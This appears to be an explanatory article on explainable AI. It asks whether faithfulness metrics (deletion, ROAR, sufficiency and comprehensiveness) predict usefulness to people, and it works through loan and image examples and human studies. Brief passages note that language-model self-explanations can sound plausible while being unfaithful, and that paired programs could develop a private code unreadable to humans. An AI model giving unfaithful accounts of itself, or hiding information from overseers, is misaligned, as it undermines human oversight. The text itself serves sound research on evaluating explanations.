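# Do faithfulness metrics predict whether explanations help people, and why is it hard to find out?

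## Faithful explanations and useful explanations

Banks use machine-learning models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. Most of these models are too complicated for anyone to trace an output back through the arithmetic. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make those outputs understandable. It develops explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and produce something a person can read, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most.

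Researchers usually score explanation methods on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. A program can estimate faithfulness without human participants. The assumption behind the scoring is that a more faithful explanation helps its reader more. Testing that assumption requires experiments with people, which few researchers run.

### One rejected applicant

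A hypothetical lender uses a model that computes a score from four facts about an applicant. The score starts at 530 points. The model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of yearly income and 4 for every year of credit history, and subtracts 1.5 for every percent of the credit limit in use and 30 for every recent missed payment. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. One applicant earns $50,000 a year, has four years of credit history, uses 70 percent of the credit limit and has missed no payments. The applicant's score is 530 + 100 + 16 − 105 = 541, so the lender refuses the loan.

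A feature attribution explains such a decision by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. Here is one for this applicant:

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousands of dollars) | 50 | 55 | +2 | −10 |
| Credit history (years) | 4 | 10 | +4 | −24 |
| Credit limit in use (percent) | 70 | 30 | −1.5 | −60 |
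| Recent missed payments | 0 | 0.5 | −30 | +15 |

The average score is 620, and the four contributions add up to −79, which gives the applicant's score of 541. Heavy use of the credit limit accounts for most of the drop. Reducing that use to 30 percent would raise the score to 601, just enough for approval.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method behind the last column, which they named SHAP. For a model that only adds things up, and whose features vary independently, a SHAP value is simply the weight times the distance from the average. Most models are messier, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. SHAP then starts from the average prediction, fills in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Since the size of a step depends on what came before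 it, the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here F is the full set of features, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. Four features have 24 orders, and the number grows so fast with more features that practical versions of SHAP approximate the sum.

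LIME, an older method introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, copies with some of the words removed) and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear formula to imitate the model's outputs on these copies, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of features keeps the formula short. The formula's weights are the explanation, and they hold only near that input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the weights have sampling error because the copies are drawn at random. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fit returns exactly the SHAP values if the copies are weighted in one particular way, but LIME's usual weighting does not give this result.

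If a language model had judged the application, the applicant could ask it for a free-text explanation, and it might write that high card use and a short credit history outweighed a clean payment record. Anyone could read that explanation, but nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation that produced the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that training text generators on explanations written by people encourages text that sounds right but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

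### Faithfulness, usefulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is also called correctness or fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating it as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and will be wrong somewhere. Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with a complex model's true reasons, so they rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the features the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

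Usefulness is how much better people do a stated task with the explanation than without it. Suppose the lender's phone staff try to predict what the model will decide. If they get 60 of 100 applications right without feature attributions and 75 right with them, the attributions raise their accuracy on that task by 15 percentage points. A different task or a different group would give a different number. An attribution that helps an applicant decide which debt to pay down may not help a lawyer looking for discrimination.

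Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks, regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was right. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness or usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. In their example, a judge relies on a model's forecast of reoffending, and they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to show the judge. Studies reviewed in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) give this worry some support, since people often found a language model's account of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

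Readers' approval of an explanation does not show that it is useful either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations with people. Explanations made participants feel they understood the model better, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results.

### How faithfulness and usefulness come apart

Suppose the lender replaces its model with one that adds up 112 weighted features, and sends each rejected applicant all the weights to four decimal places. This explanation is perfectly faithful, and an auditor with the application form and a spreadsheet could use it to reproduce the score exactly. But an applicant trying to find one change that would reverse the decision will probably do no better with the list than without it. When Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME, they recognized that no user can be expected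 to take in hundreds of weighted features, yet complete faithfulness generally requires describing the whole model. LIME therefore caps the number of features it lists, which gives up some faithfulness to make the list readable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility for systems in which one program turns a model's internal state into text and another rebuilds the state from that text. The two programs could end up using a private code that preserves the information but is gibberish to human readers.

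In the four-feature example, the phone staff could instead get a one-sentence explanation, that the model rejects anyone who uses more than half of their credit limit. This is partly wrong because it leaves out the other three features. An applicant who uses 70 percent of the limit but has ten years of history, no missed payments and an income of $80,000 scores 625 and gets the loan. Still, if heavy card use accounts for most rejections, staff who remember the sentence might predict 85 of 100 decisions correctly, against 75 with the exact attributions, which would make the cruder explanation more useful for this task.

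An explanation that improves people's decisions isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and doubt the odd ones, so their decisions improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

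*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes calling an explanation faithful if people who have seen it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This has the advantage of making free-text explanations testable, but it also makes one kind of usefulness part of the definition of faithfulness. The one-sentence rule about credit limits would pass such a test. A researcher who adopted this definition could no longer ask whether faithfulness leads to better predictions, because the answer would be yes by definition.

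A faithfulness score can predict whether an explanation helps people only if the explanation reflects the model and the reader gains from that. Credit law requires both. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of the rule, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. European law is similar. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to a description of the procedure "actually applied",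 in a form the customer can understand. Handing over the algorithm, which is much like handing over the list of 112 weights, is not enough.

Even a short, accurate list of reasons can leave out the one the applicant most needs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure uses a method related to SHAP, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default), while either alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method averages over the orders in which the factors can be added, so it assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, and a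 notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the history or the card use would remove the full 4, more than fixing either of the listed problems. If the card-use figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. That rule can also miss factors that matter. When two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so both would drop off the list.

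### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and most later work uses its terms.

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a stand-in for quality, such as a faithfulness metric or the length of the explanation.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. For the loan model, volunteers might read an application and an attribution and predict the decision.
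- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users in front of the real task: loan officers reviewing live cases, or rejected applicants deciding what to change before they reapply.

Evaluations further down the list are more expensive but give stronger evidence about actual use. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought metrics suit methods that are still immature and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Their main condition was that metrics work best once experiments with people have already validated the kind of explanation in question. On this view, a high score without such an experiment is not evidence that an explanation is useful. They listed the question of which metrics can stand in for which real tasks as an open problem.

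Some researchers prefer metrics to studies with people on principle. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects the arguments. One is that studies with people favour simple explanations close to what participants expected over explanations that track the model better. This is a good objection to asking people which explanation is more faithful, but a much weaker one to measuring usefulness, because an explanation too complicated to help should score badly.

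### How often researchers test with people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research publications. Their first query looked for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning", or for the field's abbreviation, XAI. It matched 18,254 papers, excluding reviews and papers not in English. A second query narrowed these to the 253 whose title or abstract also had "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

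Three people then scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found a human evaluation in the other 128. Those 128 are 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

The division counts the 18,001 papers that failed the second query as having no human evaluation, although nobody read them. Many could have had one. The query did not search full texts, so it missed any experiment absent from the abstract. Its word list also lacks "study" and "participants", so an abstract announcing "a user study with 40 participants" would not match on those words. Abstracts are an unreliable guide anyway. The screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) kept papers that never mentioned a user study but whose results suggested one.

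A comparison with Rong and colleagues suggests that the undercount is large. Their keywords did include "user study" and "participant", and they found 97 papers with human evaluations in five years of just nine conferences. They defined explanation research more broadly, so the two counts are not exactly comparable. Even so, 128 is a very low total for a decade of the entire literature. Suh and colleagues note that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7 percent.

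Counts based on the contents of papers are higher. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and about one in five had evaluated the method with users. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. About 11 percent claimed a user study, while 56 percent claimed to have tested faithfulness. The share with user studies was about 19 percent in smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference in 2025. In a spot check of only 25 answers, the language model agreed with the researchers 88 percent of the time.

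The 0.7 percent is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the share at the leading conferences is more likely between a tenth and a fifth. Both figures are generous in that they include human evaluations of any kind. Many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which measures plausibility. Thirteen did not report how many people took part.

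Practice outside the published papers looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project where they had used an explanation method. To check the explanations, 44 percent had compared them with expert knowledge, 35 percent had used quantitative metrics, and 12 percent had run a user study.

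## Scoring faithfulness and checking the score

Most faithfulness metrics work by altering the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and measuring how much the model's output changes. The metrics differ in what they alter and what they replace it with, and these choices often determine which explanation method scores best.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common metric comes from image classification, where researchers usually draw a feature attribution over the picture as a saliency map, with stronger colours on the pixels that mattered more. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion score in its usual form:

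1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map.
2. Replace the top few with a constant colour, such as black.
3. Run the model on the altered picture and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat until the whole picture is gone, plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in order of importance, and a larger area is better.

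Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because restoring an oval region onto a plain one can make a classifier predict a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, but it works badly for deletion because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

Both scores assume that the output changes because the model loses or gains information it uses, but it might change because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Both scores also ignore most of what a person sees in a saliency map. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, rescaled one map to produce versions whose highlights ranged from a broad glow to a small spot. All the versions got identical deletion and insertion scores because the order of the pixels stayed the same, although some versions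 might help a reader much more than others.

### A deletion score by hand

Suppose a model divides a picture into five patches and computes a bird score. Each patch has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. For this picture the score is 90. Two saliency maps compete to explain it:

| Patch | Weight | Brightness | Map A | Map B |
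|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 2 |

Map A gives each patch its weight times its brightness. Map B does the same after subtracting 0.5 (mid-grey) from the brightness. If the average patch is mid-grey and the patches vary independently, map B contains the SHAP values.

Deletion with black removes the patches in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 for map A and 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 for map B. The bird score falls like this:

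| Patches turned black | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 34.8 |
| Map B | 90 | 70 | 52 | 22 | 15 | 0 | 40.8 |

Each step covers a fifth of the picture, so its area is 0.2 times the average of the scores before and after it. For map A that gives 0.2 × (75 + 50 + 31 + 14.5 + 3.5) = 34.8. Map A has the smaller area, so it scores better.

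Now replace the removed patches with mid-grey and keep everything else the same:

| Patches turned grey | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 90 | 85 | 75 | 67 | 67 | 65 | 74.3 |
| Map B | 90 | 80 | 72 | 67 | 65 | 65 | 72.3 |

Map B scores better this time, but both maps are correct. Map A shows how much the score would drop if each patch were black, and map B shows how much it would drop if each patch were grey. In any linear model, replacing feature *i* lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight, $x_i$ its value and $r_i$ the replacement. The attribution that ranks features by this quantity gets the best deletion score, so the choice of replacement determines which attribution scores best.

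The same thing happens with real networks. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image classifier. It tested eleven replacements for the deleted pixels, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, and the methods' deletion rankings changed substantially depending on which replacement was used.

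Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training data. Picard and colleagues think insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly bring the picture back within the range of the training data. They also found that, among the existing replacements, the ones that removed more information produced stranger pictures.

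Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve this. If a model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background will add more snow, so the evidence stays in the picture. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each model, a replacement image that leaves the model's last layer with no information. This improved the trade-off, but scores for different models are no longer based on the same replacement.

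### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the strange pictures by including such pictures in training. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), computes an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. If the attribution found the pixels that carry the information, the new model should do badly.

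On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was 76.68 percent accurate. With a random 90 percent of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop had therefore come from the pictures being unfamiliar to the original network, since the information needed to classify them was largely still there. Three common attribution methods that had looked good under plain deletion did no better than random rankings after retraining, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an attribution, clearly beat random rankings.

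Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data where they knew that only four of the 16 features carried information. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the useful features.

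ROAR assumes that the new model relies on the same features as the old one. If two features carry the same information, a retrained model can switch to the second when the first is removed, and the score will not show that the original model used the first. The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Finally, ROAR scores an explanation method as a whole, so it cannot be used to judge whether one particular explanation is faithful.

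Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved ROAR scores by blurring saliency maps, although blurring cannot add information about the model. One kind of blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. On ROAD, a variant meant to fix some of ROAR's problems, the counts were 78 and 76.

The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid blocks, which are harder to compensate for than scattered missing pixels. On a set of bird photographs, retrained models were 71 percent accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28 percent accurate when the removed half was a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice of pixels used the model. A good ROAR score may therefore reflect the shape of the highlighted region.

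### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, the standard metrics come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let *R* be the words an explanation selects and *s* the probability the model gives to its original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

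A high comprehensiveness score is good because deleting the selected words should make the model less confident in its answer. The sufficiency score, despite its name, should be low, because the selected words should be enough to preserve the answer.

Say a model gives a 0.90 probability that the review "A superb, moving film" is positive, and the explanation selects "superb". With that word alone, the probability is 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.02, which is very good. Without it, the probability is still 0.86 because of "moving", so comprehensiveness is 0.04, which is very poor. "Superb" is enough for the model to reach its answer, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the explanation that the answer depended on that word. Both metrics also assume that the model handles sentence fragments sensibly, which is the text version of the strange-picture problem.

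### Overlap with a known region

Localisation metrics compare a saliency map with where the evidence is supposed to be. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its strongest pixel falls inside a box people drew around the object, and the metric is the share of maps that hit. *ERASER* also has a version for text, which compares the selected words with the passages people marked.

The pointing game assumes that the model uses the same parts of an image that people use. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to this, using the example of a car on a road. If the model recognizes the car partly from the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, but doing so would lower the map's score. When people draw the boxes, the metric is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

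Researchers can avoid the objection by building a task where they know what the model must be using, but such tasks tend to be very simple. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried this with rule-generated images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, but they had to use such simple models that they learned little about realistic ones.

### Editing the input to a free-text explanation

A free-text explanation has no scores to rank, so a tester edits the input and checks whether the explanation mentions edits that change the output. With the language model that judges loan applications, the tester might add a sentence saying that the applicant recently changed jobs, then ask for a new decision and explanation. If the decision changes from approval to refusal, and repeated runs show that this was not chance, the job change caused the refusal. An explanation that still mentions only income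 and card use has left out that cause.

The test assumes that a faithful explanation would mention whatever changed the decision. It can catch an omission, but passing it does not show that the rest of the explanation is true. An explanation that repeats every detail of the application would always pass. The test reveals much less when an edit leaves the decision unchanged.

Some newer metrics work on the explanation instead. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses one called LExT. In one part, the model writes five questions based on its own explanation, then judges whether the explanation contains enough to answer them. This is a weak test of faithfulness because the questions come from the explanation itself, so a detailed but made-up explanation could score well. Another part rewrites the explanation to support a different answer.

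### Testing the metrics for reliability

Psychologists check that a new questionnaire gives consistent results before they trust it. Tomsett and colleagues were early to apply the same standard to faithfulness metrics. They trained a small image classifier to 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and used all 10,000 test pictures. They compared four attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, and an edge detector that draws outlines without using the model.

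They scored all five in three ways. The first removed up to 100 pixels, starting with the most important, and averaged the drop in output, much as deletion does. The second removed the least important pixels first, which should change the output little if the map is good. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the change in output with that pixel's attribution. They ran each metric with two kinds of replacement for the pixels, the average colour and random colours.

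Their first check was whether a metric ranked the methods the same way from one picture to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical for every picture, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest was 0.37. The lowest was 0.04.

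The metrics also disagreed with one another. When the most important pixels were removed first, SHAP or a related method scored best, depending on what replaced the pixels. Removing the least important first roughly reversed the order and put the edge detector among the best, although it doesn't use the model at all. An edge detector gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and removing those areas affects the classifier little. The single-pixel metric correlated only weakly with the first metric, at 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the attribution method. Even the same metric with two different replacements correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

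Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network on one dataset, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. The low alphas apply to individual pictures. Averages over 10,000 pictures were quite precise, so a metric could still rank methods stably overall. But an experiment with people may use only a few dozen pictures, which makes the inconsistency matter more. The inconsistency also weakens any correlation between the metric and usefulness.

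### Disagreement between metrics

Later comparisons show similar reversals. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) scored seven methods on ImageNet. RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their metrics, had the best insertion score but came fifth on deletion. XRAI came second on insertion and last on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this happens because sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they restore more of the secondary evidence.

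Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on-off features in which a different explanation scores best on each of three metrics, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-ranked features. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution implies and the change that occurs. With every feature on, the model's output is 20, and switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

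| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution matches the four single-feature changes perfectly, but it has the worst sufficiency because its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The example has no noise, and every score is exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics test different claims a reader might take from the same explanation: that the numbers predict changes in the output, that the output depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support it. An auditor should choose the metric that matches the claim the explanation will be used to make. The example was built to produce a disagreement, so it does not show how often one occurs in practice.

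*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* introduces FaithMATE, a framework that optimizes a language model for one metric of how faithful its written reasoning is, then checks whether its scores on other faithfulness metrics also rise. The paper concludes that current metrics capture different notions of faithfulness. It recommends documenting what each metric measures and where it fails, rather than searching for a single universal score.

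Researchers still use the older metrics. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes deletion as the most commonly used faithfulness metric for images, and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of language models, calls sufficiency and comprehensiveness widely adopted. *CID* (2025) uses the same pair to compare methods on tabular data. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, list deletion, insertion and the pointing game among current options for images and note that none is an absolute standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws on Tomsett and colleagues in its reporting checklist, which asks researchers to use several different metrics and report where the metrics disagree.

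### A separate claim for each metric

If people in an experiment predicted the bird model's scores more accurately with map B than with map A, a researcher who had scored the maps by deletion with grey would report that the more faithful map was more useful. A researcher who had used black would report the opposite from the same maps and participants. "Faithfulness predicts usefulness" is therefore a different claim for each metric and, for deletion, for each replacement value.

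This also lets researchers fool themselves. Someone who tries three metrics with eleven replacement values each has 33 correlations to choose from. Even if faithfulness were unrelated to usefulness, we would expect one or two of them to pass the usual 5 percent significance test. It is safest to choose the metric and the replacement value before collecting any data from people, and to publish the results for the alternatives as well.

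## Choosing what counts as useful

Usefulness depends on the task, so anyone who wants to compare it with faithfulness must first choose a task. The basic measure is the same for all of them. Some participants do the task with the explanation, a no-explanation control does it without, and the researcher subtracts:

$$\text{gain} = \text{performance with the explanation} - \text{performance without it}$$

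In the earlier example, the lender's phone staff went from 60 correct predictions in 100 to 75, a gain of 15 percentage points. The control is essential because staff who get 75 right with an explanation might have got 80 right without it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also normalizes the gain by dividing it by the room for improvement. For the phone staff that is 0.15 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, so the attributions removed 37.5 percent of the errors. If accuracy on an easier set of applications rose from 90 to 95 percent, the plain gain would be only 5 points, but the normalized gain would be 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. The two measures can therefore rank the same results in opposite orders. The normalized gain becomes unstable when the control group's accuracy is nearly perfect, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance differences.

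### Seven possible tasks

| Task | What a participant does with the loan model | What a gain leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's decision on an application | Whether the person would make better decisions |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees one decision, then predicts the decision if the applicant's income were higher | Whether the person can predict decisions on very different applications |
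| Joint accuracy of person and AI | Sees the model's advice and makes the final decision | Whether the person understands the advice or just follows it more often |
| Knowing when to distrust the AI | Accepts or overrules each piece of advice | Whether the person also overrules more good advice |
| Finding a fault | Looks for a flaw the researchers planted, such as a penalty for certain postcodes | Whether the person would find a flaw nobody planted |
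| Learning a skill | Studies explained decisions, then assesses new applications alone | Whether the explanations were true of the model |
| Acting on advice | Chooses a change to a refused application, and the model scores it again | Whether a real applicant could make that change |

The simulation tasks are the closest to faithfulness because participants only have to work out how the model behaves. That makes these tasks a good place to look for a link between faithfulness and usefulness, but few people need to predict a model's output when they can run the model.

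Counterfactual simulation also depends on which changes to the input the researcher asks about. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore uses two scores. Precision is the share of changed inputs on which people's guesses match the model's output, and generality is how varied those inputs are. An explanation that only helps people guess the output for near-copies of the original input could have perfect precision but very little generality.

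Joint accuracy is closer to what a lender cares about, but an unfaithful explanation can also raise it. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants and the staff alone are right about 65. Any explanation that persuades staff to follow the model every time will raise joint accuracy to 80%, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers can detect this by scoring staff decisions separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

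Finding a fault and acting on advice both depend heavily on faithfulness. An explanation that leaves out a postcode penalty can't help anyone find it, and an applicant who was refused a loan needs to know which change would alter the decision. Faithfulness matters less for learning a skill, because explanations that teach sound lending principles would help a trainee even if the model used different ones.

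### Hase and Bansal's simulation experiment

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an early, carefully controlled simulation experiment with two classifiers. One labelled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80 percent of the time. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) later used the experiment's results to check trained agents against people.

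They tested five explanation methods:

- LIME listed up to five features and their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that would flip the prediction.
- Prototype showed a similar typical example and the features that made it similar. This method needs its own classifier, so its users were predicting a different model.
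- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a different dataset and method. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 2,166 responses from 39 tests, or about four tests for each combination of dataset and method.

The forward simulation test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's predictions.
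2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

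Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four precautions. They tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, which gives away the output. They first measured accuracy without explanations. They balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so participants could not do well just by working out the correct label. Finally, they required an answer to every question, because a method whose rules covered only a few inputs could otherwise have looked good if participants skipped the rest.

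The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. Each response counts twice, once under its dataset and once under its type of test.

| Method | Movie reviews | Census records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
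| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 estimates, we would expect about one to be significant at the 5 percent level even if no explanation helped anyone, so the evidence for these two is modest. The other 18 are not evidence that the methods fail, because their margins of error allow a gain of more than 10 points in 16 cases and of 6 or 7 points in the other two.

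Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but practice may have contributed. Everyone took the test without explanations first, then saw the same examples and answered the same questions again. A group that repeated the test without ever getting explanations would have shown how much practice alone helped.

One of their failed cases shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for a particular question. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the prediction. The edited review replaced it with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help participants answer. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this edit were correct.

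### Language models explaining themselves

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reported a similar test of free-text explanations. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The language model GPT-4 answered each question and either reasoned step by step before the answer or justified the answer afterwards.

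The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. The experiment covered 50 questions, each with seven follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one follow-up each. The other four came from fixed kinds of edit: adding context, replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", or reversing an assumption.

In the first phase, volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Each time, they had to choose yes or no, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and write a sentence or so about how they decided.

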